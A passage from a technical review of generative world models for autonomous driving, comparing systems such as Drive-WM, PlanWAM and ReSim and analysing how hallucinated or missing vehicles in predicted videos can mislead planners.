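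A forecast would have to start from the road and then predict the paths, because a real street has its lanes before any car drives on them. DriveDreamer-2 starts from the paths and can produce several different roads for the same set. Users control how often a car cuts in through what they type, and the program determines how the ego vehicle responds. The conference version of *DriveDreamer-2* (2025) includes the script for a cut-in, in which the function for the ego vehicle's path takes a safe distance as a setting. Developers can therefore generate a hundred cut-ins for a training set, but the videos provide no evidence about whether the car now in the next lane will cut in.

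Another experiment shows how much the requirements for training and forecasting differ. Zhao and colleagues added generated videos to the training data of a detection and tracking system. They generated one set from a real first frame and another without any real image. In the second set, the car colours and street backgrounds differed markedly from the real scene.

| Training data | FVD of the generated video (lower is better) | Detection precision (mAP) | Tracking accuracy (AMOTA) | Identity switches |
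|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | – | 31.7 | 28.9 | 687 |
| Real, plus video from a real first frame | 55.7 | 32.6 | 31.2 | 542 |
| Real, plus video without a real image | 105.1 | 32.9 | 31.3 | 593 |

The videos that resembled the recorded street less were slightly more useful on the main measures, which the team attributes to their greater variety. The margins are small, and the tracker confused objects with one another more often with these videos than with the other set. But a detector needs only images that match their labels, so a generated car can differ in color from the recorded one as long as it is in the right box. If the generator fails to draw a car in a labeled box, it harms offline training by teaching the detector to report a car where the image shows none.

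This experiment used layouts from the nuScenes recordings, so it supports redrawing real layouts but doesn't test whether layouts written by the language model improve training.

The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists both DriveDreamer versions among models for adding training data, covering more scenarios or evaluating a policy. Zeng and colleagues consider it an open question how much, if at all, realistic video improves planning. Some of DriveDreamer's developers have since returned to planning with DriveDreamer-Policy, a 2026 model that combines generation and planning and is cited in *NativeDrive* (2026).

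### Content between learned alternatives

Even with a perfect layout, the diffusion process still has to fill in much of the video, including everything outside the boxes. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that diffusion models can hallucinate even when the sample obeys its conditioning. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) identified one way this happens. The model interpolates between two modes, or clusters of likely outcomes, and produces something in the gap, where the training data has nothing.

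Take a car that either stays on the motorway or takes the exit. The two paths are $d = 4$ metres apart, with a crash barrier between them. During denoising, the model sees a noisy position $x$ and has to estimate the true one, which is either 0 or $d$. If both are equally common and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate is

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{d}{1+e^{-d\,(x-d/2)/\sigma^2}}$$

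With half a metre of noise, this estimate rises from nearly 0 to nearly 4 metres as $x$ crosses a strip 27 centimetres wide. With 10 centimetres of noise, late in the process, the strip is about one centimetre wide. Neural networks learn smooth functions more easily than sudden steps. A network that spreads the rise over a wider strip will sometimes produce a position in the middle, which puts the car in the barrier.

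Aithal and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples and found some in the empty gaps. When they replaced the learned function with the exact one, those samples disappeared. More training data made them rarer, and so did moving two clusters further apart. In another test, the training images contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but around 5% of the generated images repeated a shape. The mixing took place in the network's internal features, where a region between "square at the top" and "square at the bottom" produced squares in both places. The nearest equivalent in traffic would be a waiting car that appears at the side street and in the ego vehicle's lane at once.

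Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, confirmed the link with smoothness and derived a lower limit for the probability density that a diffusion model gives to an impossible sample:

$$p_\theta(x) \ge C_b \exp\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right) > 0$$

The score is the direction in which a sample becomes more probable, and the network learns it to remove noise. $S$ is an upper limit on the score's size, and $L$ limits how abruptly the score can change. $\delta$ is the sample's distance from the region where real data lies, and $C_b$ is the lowest density at that region's edge. The right-hand side never reaches zero, and it is larger for impossible samples close to real ones and for smoother scores. A training method that makes the score less smooth reduced hallucinations by up to about a quarter in image tests.

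*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also sharpens the score between clusters. Dynamic Guidance uses a classifier at each step to find the most likely alternative and steers the sample towards it. Bhosale and colleagues observed that this made the model's samples less varied. That would be a serious defect in a planner, because if the half-hidden car pulls out one time in five, steering every sample towards the most likely outcome could remove the dangerous outcome from the set.

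Smoothing can also explain how a diffusion model produces new data instead of copying its training set, as Chen (2025) shows in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*. A driving model needs some of this ability, because no recording contains the exact street ahead. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) applies the account by Aithal and colleagues to video diffusion. But all these experiments used toy data, still images or general video, so they don't show how many of a driving model's false cars come from interpolation.

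DriveDreamer may have a related problem in its layouts. ActionFormer uses continuous functions to turn a normally distributed random vector into layout features. If some draws put a car to the left of the barrier and others put it to the right, some draws in between must put it in the barrier. Such draws may be very rare, but training cannot remove them completely while the car can still appear on either side.

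### DrivingGPT's comparison with diffusion

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *DrivingGPT*, suggest that model type matters. Like GAIA-1, DrivingGPT is an autoregressive model that predicts image tokens, but it also predicts action tokens in the same sequence. They compared it with Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model they fine-tuned on the same driving data. In their example, the diffusion model made one object appear suddenly and another fade away, while DrivingGPT kept the objects in its scene consistent.

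The authors made this qualitative comparison themselves and illustrate it with selected frames. They do not count how often either model adds or loses an object. For longer videos, they measured realism using FVD, which at 64 frames was 507 for DrivingGPT and 1,079 for the diffusion model.

Chen and colleagues attribute the vanishing objects to the diffusion model's lack of historical information, but that lack is not necessarily due to diffusion. Stable Video Diffusion extends a single image, whereas DrivingGPT continues a long video from its previous eight frames. If a van hides a car in the single image, the car may still be visible in one of the eight frames. The diffusion model by Goff and colleagues also works from several past frames, so a fairer test would give both types of model the same history. In a later simulator test, models of both types left out events.

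## Drive-WM: choosing a manoeuvre by comparing imagined videos

Drive-WM, a diffusion model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, generates a separate video for each path a vehicle could take and selects the path whose video scores best. Neither GAIA-1 nor DriveDreamer chose manoeuvres this way. *Driving into the Future* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) presents Drive-WM as the first driving world model compatible with existing end-to-end planners, which are networks that turn camera images directly into a path.

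### The planning loop

The candidate paths come from VAD, an end-to-end planner published earlier by another group. VAD normally receives a single command indicating the route's direction. Drive-WM runs it with each of three commands, "go straight", "turn left" and "turn right", to get three paths from the same camera images. It then converts each path into a series of displacements $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$, one per time step.

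The world model then generates a video for each path. It is conditioned on the current camera images, the current boxes and map, a short text about the scene, and the displacement for each frame. These inputs don't include the future positions of other vehicles, so the model generates their movements itself.

Each video has six views, one for each camera on the car that recorded the nuScenes dataset. Neighbouring cameras see overlapping parts of the street, and at first the generated views often disagreed there. Wang, He and colleagues therefore generated three views that do not overlap, then filled in the three between them to match. This raised the number of matching points in neighbouring views from 46% to 94% of the number in real images. But this agreement can mislead a planner. If two generated views both show an empty side street, the second is not independent evidence, as a second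 real camera's view would be, because the model made it to fit the first.

To score a video, Drive-WM runs an object detector and a map-reading network on the generated frames. The map reward favours paths that stay clear of the kerb and follow the centre of the lane. The object reward favours distance from other road users, both ahead and to the side. For path $i$ with generated video $\hat x_i$, the total is

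$$R_i = R_{\text{map}}(\hat x_i)\times R_{\text{object}}(\hat x_i)$$

The system picks the path with the highest total and repeats the procedure for the next time step, so the plan grows like a tree. In the paper's opening example, driving straight looks safe at first, but the video for the following step shows the ego vehicle too close to the car in front, so the system plans a lane change to the left.

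A detector can only report the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. For other hazards, such as a large puddle, Wang, He and colleagues also tried using GPT-4V, a general model that accepts images and text, to evaluate the videos. ReSim, a later world model, uses a trained reward model instead. Any such method can evaluate only what the world model has generated.

### Results on recorded drives

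Like DriveDreamer's planning test, Drive-WM's was open-loop and used nuScenes recordings. It measured the planned path's distance from the human driver's path and its rate of collisions with recorded road users. Both figures below are averages over predictions of one, two and three seconds.

| Source of VAD's command | Distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded command | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
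| A random command | 1.02 m | 0.93% |
| Drive-WM, map reward only | 0.85 m | 0.39% |
| Drive-WM, object reward only | 0.80 m | 0.27% |
| Drive-WM, both rewards | 0.80 m | 0.26% |

Comparing generated futures clearly beat choosing at random, and most of the improvement in safety came from the object reward. But a random command is a weak baseline, because it may send the planner left on a road with no left turn, while a real vehicle's route already specifies whether to turn. With the recorded command, VAD did slightly better than Drive-WM on both measures. The experiment therefore shows that the videos help choose which of three directions suits the road. It provides little evidence that they help decide whether to hold speed or brake at a side street, since none of the three commands concerns speed.

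The test scenes were recordings, so the vehicle's choices never changed how other road users moved. If a path would have forced a cyclist to swerve, the cyclist still rode straight on. The next camera images also came from the recording, so a poor choice could not lead the system into an unfamiliar position where its next prediction would be worse.

In a second experiment, Wang, He and colleagues moved the ego vehicle half a metre to the side, a position unfamiliar to VAD, and VAD's collision rate rose from 0.22% to 1.59%. They then used the world model offline to generate videos from such positions and trained VAD on them, with a path back to the lane as the correct answer. The collision rate fell to 0.91%.

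### How a missing car improves the score

Suppose such a planner compares holding speed with braking at the side street where a van half hides a waiting car. Both paths follow the lane, so each gets a map reward of 0.9 (all rewards here are invented). If the video for holding speed shows the car pulling out, the object reward is only 0.1, and multiplying the two rewards gives 0.09. Braking keeps more distance, so its object reward is 0.6 and its product is 0.54, and the planner chooses to brake.

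Now suppose the video for holding speed leaves out the car. The detector finds no road user near the path, so the object reward rises to 0.9, the total rises to 0.81, and the planner holds speed. Because the formula multiplies the two rewards, a car close to the path is almost enough to rule out a manoeuvre, and omitting the car removes that check. An invented car makes a safe path score worse. A planner that picks the highest score will therefore tend to reject videos with invented cars and choose videos with missing ones.

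The score can also miss the car if the world model draws it but the detector fails to recognise it. In a separate test of video quality, Wang, He and colleagues generated videos from the recorded boxes and ran a detector on them. Its average precision was 20.7, compared with 37.8 on real footage. That gap includes cars the model drew badly or in the wrong place as well as cars it left out, so it does not measure how often cars vanish. But it shows that a detector can lose much of its accuracy on generated frames even when the world model is given the position of every car, and during planning it has no future boxes to follow.

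### Why comparing more manoeuvres can raise the risk

Consider a planner that generates one video per manoeuvre and chooses the fastest manoeuvre whose video looks clear. (Drive-WM's own reward has no term for progress, but many planners have one.) Braking is safe. Three other manoeuvres promise faster progress but conflict with a car. Each of their videos has a 10% chance of omitting that car, independently of the others. The chance that at least one unsafe manoeuvre looks clear is

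$$1-0.9^3 = 0.271$$

or about 27%. The model gets the car right in nine videos out of ten, yet the planner chooses an unsafe manoeuvre in more than a quarter of such scenes. This is a selection effect: the planner does not take a video at random but searches for one without a conflict, and here every such video is wrong. With ten unsafe manoeuvres to choose from, the chance would be 65%.

Repeated sampling can help. Suppose the planner generates three videos for each manoeuvre and accepts the manoeuvre only if all three look clear. If the errors are independent, an unsafe manoeuvre passes with a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.001$, and the chance that at least one of the three unsafe manoeuvres passes is about 0.3%. However, the planner must generate three times as many videos, and false alarms become more common. If one video in ten shows a nonexistent car blocking a safe manoeuvre, the stricter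 rule rejects that manoeuvre 27% of the time.

The benefit depends entirely on the samples being independent. Three samples from one world model differ in their random noise, but they share camera images, an encoder and training data. If the encoder has missed the headlight behind the van, all three videos will start from a street without the car. In the worst case, the three videos for a manoeuvre always agree, and the risk is back at 27%.

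Even a small shared cause of omissions makes unsafe manoeuvres much more likely to pass. Suppose that of the 10% chance of omission, 2 percentage points come from a cause that affects all three videos of a manoeuvre at once, and the rest is independent. An unsafe manoeuvre then passes about 2.05% of the time, and at least one of the three unsafe manoeuvres passes in about 6% of scenes, twenty times the rate if all omissions were independent. Sampling more videos per manoeuvre would barely lower these rates, because it reduces only the independent part.

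A blind spot may also affect every manoeuvre at once. If all the omissions came from one such cause, the planner would go wrong in 10% of scenes rather than 27%. But in those scenes every unsafe manoeuvre would look clear in every video, so there would be no disagreement that might have revealed the error.

### Model exploitation

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns a model of its environment and uses it to find actions with a high reward, call this problem model exploitation. The search ends up choosing actions that the model rates too highly. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic. Villaflor and colleagues studied a related problem, optimism bias, in which the planner treats a lucky outcome as if it could choose that outcome. Model exploitation can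 arise even in a fully predictable environment, because errors in the model are enough to cause it.

Choosing the manoeuvre with the highest score tends to select an overestimate, even if these errors average zero. Suppose several manoeuvres are equally good and the errors in the model's scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of three scores is then too high by $0.85\sigma$ on average, and the highest of 64 by about $2.3\sigma$. A wider search finds better manoeuvres but also larger errors, and beyond some point the errors may outweigh the gains.

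Drive-WM compares only three paths, all from a planner trained on human driving. It therefore avoids many actions the world model has learned nothing about, but the candidates may also lack an emergency swerve. A policy trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model searches much more extensively. Each update makes actions with a high predicted reward more likely, so the policy can learn to repeat an action that scored well only because of a flaw in the world model.

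Exploitation is easiest where training data is sparse. Most of the nuScenes driving has small steering angles and ordinary speeds. Wang, He and colleagues cut the recordings they used into 1,048 clips, grouped these by speed and steering, and drew 36 clips for each combination that occurred, repeating clips when there were fewer than 36. This gave 7,272 clips in total. Repetition stops common actions from dominating training, but a sharp turn that occurs in two recordings still provides only two examples of how other traffic behaved.

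A common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when several predictions disagree, though this cannot catch an error they all share.

### Driving on predicted states in CARLA

Drive-WM's test could not show what happens when a vehicle acts on predictions and its actions change what happens next. Hu (2022), later the first author of the GAIA-1 paper, ran this kind of closed-loop test in the driving simulator CARLA for a Cambridge thesis, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*.

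Hu's model, MILE, learned from 32 hours of simulated driving by an expert program. It compresses the camera image, the route and the speed into a latent state of 512 numbers, and a policy computes steering and acceleration from this state and a running memory. When images are available, the model uses them to correct the state at every step. Without images, it computes each action from the state it has just predicted, in a rollout.

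In the experiment that Hu calls driving in imagination, the share of time the model drove without new images varied from 0 to 60% of each two-second window. At 50%, for example, the model drove for one second on predicted states and then for one second with new images. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, did not drop significantly up to a share of 30%. Beyond that it began to fall, but it stayed well above the score of a version without memory.

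Hu trained the model at five frames a second, so thirty per cent of a two-second window is 0.6 seconds, or about three steps. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers about 8 metres in that time. The result is evidence that the model can drive through a short gap in the images, such as one caused by sun glare, but planners compare three-second forecasts, which are five times as long as that gap. New images also corrected the state in every window, so errors had little time to build up.

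Even when it received images all the time, MILE had a driving score of 61, against 88 for the expert, and hit another vehicle about once every four kilometres, so a stable score at this level doesn't show that predicted states are safe to drive on. MILE also followed a single predicted future instead of searching several for the best, so the selection effect did not arise.

Results in the same thesis suggest that small details matter a lot. When Hu halved the height and width of the images from 600 by 960 pixels, the number of red lights the vehicle ran rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per kilometre. Halving them again raised it to 2.39. Vehicle collisions also rose, from 0.24 to 0.31 and then 0.35 per kilometre. Drive-WM generates frames of 192 by 384 pixels, between the two reduced sizes. A headlight ten pixels wide in the original nuScenes image shrinks to two or three pixels at that size. The two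 systems differ too much for these rates to apply to Drive-WM, but a distant traffic light or a partly hidden car could easily become too small to affect its score.

### Planners that predict latent states

Drive-WM has to generate images, including road texture and the leaves on trees, before it can measure the distance to a car. Many newer planners predict latent states instead. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes driving systems that use the world model as a state space for planning from those that use its predictions only as an additional training signal. PlanWAM and WorldRFT illustrate the two uses.

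WorldRFT, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker Li Auto, uses prediction for training (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The network receives the current latent state and a planned path, and predicts the next latent state. The difference between the predicted and real next states is one of the training losses, which pushes the network to include information about movement in the current latent state. The planner reads that current state, so a wrong prediction cannot make a dangerous path win a comparison of futures, but it can leave the planner with a poorer description of the street.

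WorldRFT had a collision rate of 0.05% on nuScenes, compared with 0.30% for LAW, an earlier latent planner. Part of this gain came from a final stage of reinforcement learning rather than from predicting latent states. That stage gave the planner a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and it alone lowered the rate from 0.15% to 0.05%.

PlanWAM, from Southeast University and the carmaker NIO, uses a predicted future while driving. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanWAM*, first trained a network that was allowed to see the future. It received real footage from the next four seconds and compressed it into 256 tokens, which in this model are lists of numbers rather than entries in a table. The team trained these tokens to help a planner generate and rank paths, and did not require them to reproduce the footage. A second network then learned to predict the same tokens from past images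 alone, with the loss

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{N d}\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ stands for the tokens made from the real future, $\hat z$ for the predicted ones, $N$ for their number and $d$ for the length of each. Only the second network runs in the vehicle. Its predicted tokens help one module propose 64 paths and another rank them.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, PlanWAM scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 87.8 for WorldRFT. The score combines measures of collisions, road boundaries, time to collision, comfort and progress. Yang and colleagues call the benchmark closed-loop, while Xu and colleagues call it open-loop. Its developers describe it as non-reactive, meaning that a planned path has no effect on the other road users, as in Drive-WM's test.

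PlanWAM scored 93.4 without a predicted future, 93.5 with predicted tokens trained to reproduce general image features, and 93.8 with predicted tokens shaped by the planning task. It scored 95.0 when the planner received tokens made from the real future, so the best prediction gave only a quarter of the improvement that the real future gave. Yet the predicted tokens were on average very similar to the real ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The small remaining difference seems to contain much of the information that matters for choosing a path.

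PlanWAM did have fewer complete failures. The number of NAVSIM scenes with a score of zero fell from 314 for the basic planner to 237, mainly because PlanWAM ranked its candidate paths better. Failures from leaving the drivable area increased slightly. Xu and colleagues also tested PlanWAM in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, without training it there. It scored 38.7, compared with 28.9 for the best earlier planner in the comparison, but completed only 54% of the route on average. The tests that isolate the effect of the predicted future all used NAVSIM, so it is unclear how much the prediction contributes to PlanWAM's lead in HUGSIM.

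Latent prediction reduces computation. PlanWAM completes the whole procedure in about a third of a second on a data-centre processor, and uses one predicted future to judge all 64 paths. However, Drive-WM predicts what will happen if the vehicle takes a particular path, whereas PlanWAM predicts its one future from past images, and in training that future included whatever the human driver did. If drivers usually slowed at such side streets, the predicted tokens may describe a street in which the ego vehicle has slowed and the waiting car has pulled out safely. The ranking module would then judge "hold speed" using a future in which the vehicle had slowed.

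### Errors without a picture

If the half-hidden car disappears from Drive-WM's video, an engineer can see that it has gone, whereas the same error in PlanWAM would only slightly change the numbers in some of its 256 tokens. No token necessarily represents a car, and because the team did not train the tokens to reproduce images, there is no decoder to turn them into a picture of the street. An engineer can later compare the predicted tokens with tokens made from the real future, but the PlanWAM results show that a high average similarity guarantees little. Wang and colleagues warn that latent models in general may compress information about hazards, merge it with other information or make it hard to audit.

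Training the tokens for planning could help the network keep a car that affects many paths, because that car also affects the planning loss. But the loss provides little training signal for keeping a hazard that rarely made a difference in the recordings. The modules that propose and rank the paths also receive the same predicted tokens, so both may miss the same car. Wang and colleagues call such a shared error a common-mode failure.

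Developers can add a decoder to inspect the latent state. Hu trained one that turns MILE's latent state into a top-down map of lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The maps showed the light staying green in one sampled future, and turning red in another, where the vehicle stopped. Training the decoder required labelled maps, which a simulator supplies for free but which are expensive to make for real streets. The decoder can also make mistakes, so if a car is missing from the map, the latent state may have lost it or the decoder may have failed to find it.

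Some recent planners still generate images. The one in *UniDrive-WM* (2026) predicts future frames from its planned path and uses them to improve the path. Engineers can inspect these frames after a drive or a test, but no one can check them in the fraction of a second before the vehicle acts.

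## ReSim: dangerous manoeuvres missing from driving logs

A planner can reject a dangerous manoeuvre only if its world model shows the danger, but world models learn from recordings that contain very few such manoeuvres. ReSim, a diffusion model from OpenDriveLab in Shanghai and partners including NVIDIA and the University of Tübingen, is also trained on simulated ones. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained on careful driving hallucinates severely when given an action that careful drivers did not take in that situation.

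### What careful drivers leave out

Even ordinary turns are scarce in training data. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, only 12.6% of the Wisconsin group's 15,639 training clips showed a left or right turn, although about half came from accident videos. The group repeated the turning clips five times to compensate.

Bad outcomes are even rarer, partly because careful drivers tend to hold speed past a half-hidden car only when they are confident it will wait. Ten times as many recordings would mostly add more careful driving, and no company can stage collisions on public roads to obtain the missing examples.

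### What earlier models generate

When Yang and colleagues gave Vista a path that left the road, the video it generated did not follow that path. In their other examples, models trained without simulator data either ignored the path or followed it while the scene lost its structure. Vista's video is poorer even in ordinary turns. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DriVerse*, attribute this to the dominance of straight driving in its training data.

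Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, describe a similar failure, which they call optimistic bias, in models that predict which parts of space are occupied. If the car's path leads into a pedestrian, the pedestrian may vanish from the prediction, and if it leads onto a lawn, the grass may turn into asphalt. Here the world model itself generates a false safe outcome, whereas in the optimism bias that Villaflor and colleagues studied, the planner relies on a lucky one.

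In other cases the image breaks down. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows vehicles that deform when the requested paths run through each other. A checker could detect this deformation more easily than a lawn that has become a road, which looks normal. All of these papers present a competing model, and their authors chose the examples, so the pictures show that the failures occur but not how often.

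### Deliberate mistakes in a simulator

ReSim's training data has three sources. OpenDV provides 4 million clips from 1,700 hours of front-camera driving video from around the world. NAVSIM adds 85,000 clips with precisely recorded paths. The remaining 88,000 come from CARLA, the driving simulator in which Hu tested MILE, and about half of these show dangerous driving. Dangerous driving therefore makes up only about 1% of all the clips.

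To produce dangerous manoeuvres, Yang and colleagues let an expert program drive for one second and then handed control to a second program for four seconds. The second program made a slight or hard turn, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and applied full throttle behind another vehicle. The team randomly varied the settings, route, weather and time of day. These strategies all create mistakes by the ego vehicle, and none makes another driver do something like pull out of a side street.

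### Making the video follow the path

ReSim builds on CogVideoX, a general text-to-video model. The team first trained it to continue the OpenDV clips, then added paths from NAVSIM and CARLA at low resolution, and finally trained the whole model at higher resolution. ReSim takes nine recent frames and a path of eight points, and generates the next four seconds of video.

During training, the team withheld the path from half of the NAVSIM clips but never from the CARLA clips. Without a path, the model should continue as a careful driver would. The model cannot predict a sudden swerve from the frames before it, and training on swerves without their paths could have taught it to swerve unprompted.

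The ordinary diffusion loss compares each predicted frame with the real one separately. The team added a loss that compares the changes between frames:

$$L_{\text{dynamics}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N-j}\frac{1}{s}\left\lVert (d^{\,i+j}-d^{\,i})-(x^{\,i+j}-x^{\,i})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x^i$ is the real latent state of frame $i$, $d^i$ the predicted one, $N$ the number of latent frames, and $s$ a scaling factor for the typical amount of motion. With $K = 4$, the loss covers changes over one to four latent frames.

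Suppose a car should be at 0, 1 and 2 metres in three frames. One prediction places it a metre too far ahead every time, and another leaves it standing at 1 metre. The squared errors total 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so a frame-by-frame loss is lower for the car that doesn't move. The loss on changes is 0 for the first and, before scaling, 6 for the second. ReSim gives this loss a weight of 0.1, which narrows the difference in this example but still leaves the standing car with the lower total loss. The correction matters for safety because a gap that never closed was one common reason the Wisconsin group's crashes did not happen in Vista's and GEM's predictions.

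The other change was to train on the noisier half of the noise levels two-thirds of the time instead of half the time. When a training clip contains little noise, a network can restore a frame by averaging the frames around it, without learning how anything moves. The paper supports both changes with example frames rather than measurements.

### Results on ordinary driving

ReSim's video scored well for realism on nuScenes, even though ReSim was the only one of the three models compared that had not been trained on that dataset. Its FVD was 50.4 (lower is better), compared with 89.4 for Vista and 122.7 for Drive-WM. The models were not given a path to follow in this test and the recordings show normal traffic, so the scores don't measure how realistically the models show dangerous manoeuvres.

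To test whether the video follows a requested path, the team used 540 clips from Waymo's public dataset, which was also absent from ReSim's training. A separate network estimated the ego vehicle's path from each generated video, and the team measured how far that estimate was from the path actually driven.

| Video | Distance, no path given | Distance, driven path given |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
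| ReSim without CARLA data | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Real footage | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The last row shows the estimating network's own error. When the models received the path, the CARLA data reduced the distance from 1.18 to 0.86. But ReSim achieved about 70% of its improvement over Vista without the CARLA data, so that part must come from other differences, such as the base model, the real footage and the training changes.

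ReSim also works as a planner. It generates a video of the future without being given a path, and a small network reads the ego vehicle's path from the video. This scored 86.6 on NAVSIM, against 84.6 for the latent planner LAW. A similar network scored 78.4 when it received only past frames and 90.8 when it received the real future, so the generated video provided about two-thirds of the gain that the real future did. PlanWAM has since scored higher. The experiment relies on ReSim's imitation of careful drivers and does not isolate the effect of the simulated mistakes.

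### Following a dangerous path

No recording shows what would have happened if a careful driver had swerved into a barrier, so the team asked people to judge the generated videos. Fifteen participants answered 40 questions each, choosing among videos from Vista, ReSim and a version of ReSim trained without CARLA data, without knowing which model had made which. ReSim received the most votes both for realism and for following the path.

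The votes support the claim that ReSim follows unusual steering better, because people can see whether the view turns left. Participants cannot know, however, whether a cyclist in the next lane would have braked. They also compared the videos with one another, so the preferred video could still be wrong.

### From a video to a reward

ReSim scores videos with a network called Video2Reward, which was trained on 35,000 CARLA clips. The network combines features from an existing image network to predict CARLA's infraction score, a single number that falls when the vehicle hits something, leaves the road, runs a red light or drives unreasonably slowly. Unlike Drive-WM's reward, Video2Reward doesn't need an object detector designed for a particular arrangement of cameras.

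ReSim first tested whether its reward was higher for good driving than for bad. Each of 250 pairs contained the path an expert had driven and a path taken from a different scene, and the reward was correct if it was higher for the expert's path. ReSim with Video2Reward did better than the alternatives in both CARLA and NAVSIM. However, the test assumes that the borrowed path is worse. On an empty straight road, a path from another straight road may be just as safe. In a busy junction, the borrowed path may be so obviously wrong that any method would give it the lower reward.

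A harder test used 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners, Transfuser and LTF, succeeded and the other failed. ReSim generated a video for each planner's path, and the system chose the path with the higher reward.

| Choice of path | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Vista's reward | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without CARLA data | 69.7 |
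| ReSim | 74.1 |
| The better path in every scene | 94.2 |

These scores allow a rough estimate of how often each method chose correctly. The two planners' averages add up to 94.9. Since the better paths average 94.2, the worse ones average only 0.7. If $p$ is the share of correct choices and the scores within each group are similar, then

$$0.7 + 93.5\,p = 74.1, \qquad p \approx 0.79$$

ReSim thus chose the failing path in about one scene in five. The share of correct choices was about 74% without CARLA data and 63% with Vista's reward, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the simulated driving data from CARLA improved the choice in a net of roughly 14 of the 300 scenes, and the paper gives no margin of error for this difference.

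The comparison with Vista changes both the world model and the reward, because Vista's reward is based on how uncertain its predictions are, while ReSim's comes from Video2Reward. The Wisconsin group scored both of its world models with the same reward, using 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two newer planners disagreed. Choices between their plans scored 63.7 out of 100 when based on Vista's videos and 78.3 when based on the group's own model, while the best possible choices scored 95.9. The group trained its model on real accident videos rather than simulated ones, so the benefit of showing a model dangerous driving does not depend on CARLA. The scenes and planners differ from those in the ReSim paper, so the two sets of scores cannot be used to rank the models.

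ReSim is too slow to have made these choices on the road, since it takes two minutes to generate a four-second video on a data-centre processor. The team also let a simple driving policy react to ReSim's videos over several rounds, as in a simulator, but this was only an illustration, and they did not measure how accurate the simulated drives were.

### How much a simulated crash can teach

ReSim is meant to learn what streets look like from real footage and what dangerous steering does from CARLA. Its developers did not test it on recorded accidents, so it is unclear whether this combination lets it simulate crashes on real streets correctly. The Wisconsin group's accident scenes would suit such a test, but the group compared only Vista, GEM and its own model.

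Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring what simulated crashes contribute. They trained their model, PhyGenesis, on 4.6 hours of nuScenes driving and 9.7 hours of CARLA clips rich in collisions and road departures. In tests where another vehicle caused the danger, adding the CARLA clips lowered the FVD from 89.8 to 77.8 and raised a score for physical plausibility from 0.84 to 0.87. In tests where the ego vehicle caused it, the FVD also fell, but the plausibility score stayed at 0.71. All of these test clips also came from CARLA and were restyled to look like nuScenes. The results therefore show that the model learned CARLA's crashes, whose physics may differ from that of real crashes.

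Zhou and colleagues also correct the requested path, which addresses a problem that more crash footage alone may not solve. When a simulated car hits a barrier in CARLA, it stops, and so does its recorded path. But a planner's proposed path continues through the waiting car at 50 km/h. In training, smooth paths like this nearly always came with a clear road, so the easiest way for a model to match the path is to remove the car. ReSim's better path-following could make this problem worse.

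PhyGenesis first converts the proposed paths into ones that the vehicles could physically travel. In one example, a path through a guardrail becomes a collision and a stop. In tests where the ego vehicle made mistakes, this correction reduced the average distance from the simulated truth from 1.78 to 0.65. But PhyGenesis needs the future paths of the surrounding vehicles as input. If an earlier stage has lost the half-hidden car, PhyGenesis has no path for it and can't account for a collision with it.

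The same issue affects the Wisconsin group's accident test. The models received the path that the ego vehicle actually drove, including the part after the impact, and a sudden stop in that path could have been a clue that a crash had occurred. The group's NAVSIM test has no such clue because the planners proposed the paths.

### Reactions of other road users

A video can follow the ego vehicle's path perfectly and still show the wrong traffic. Suppose ReSim receives "hold speed" at the side street and generates a steady drive past an empty entrance. The estimated path matches the requested one, so the measured distance between them is close to zero even though a car is missing.

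In the CARLA clips, software controls the other vehicles. If the ego vehicle forces a lane change, the recording shows how that software responds, which may be very different from how a startled driver would respond. Simulated data therefore cannot show whether the oncoming car that swerved in GAIA-1's video behaved realistically. NAVSIM cannot show this either, because its other road users never respond. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ReSim may hallucinate in complex scenes with several road users.

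Later work handles other traffic in different ways. Zhou and colleagues criticise ReSim's simulated data for recording only the ego vehicle's path and a single camera view. Half of their own CARLA recordings centre on another vehicle that drives badly. Yan and colleagues instead start from real recordings and replace the ego vehicle's path with one that leads into a building or another car. They then shift the recorded future to match the new viewpoint:

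$$O'_{t+k}(v') = O_{t+k}\big(T_k(v')\big)$$

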